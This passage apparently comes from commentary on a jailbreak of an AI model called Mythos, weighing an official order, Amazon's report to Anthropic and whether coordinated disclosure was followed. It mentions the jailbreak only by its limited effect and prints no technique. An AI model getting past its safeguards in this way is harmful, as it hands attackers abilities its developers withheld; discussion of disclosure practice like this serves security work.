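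The jailbreak also appears to have offered attackers very little. If it had given them Mythos's full abilities, the same order might have looked prudent, and publishing Amazon's report would have been reckless. The case therefore can't show whether officials generally overreact to private reports. Amazon and Anthropic could publish the date Anthropic first received the report, which would settle whether Amazon followed coordinated disclosure.
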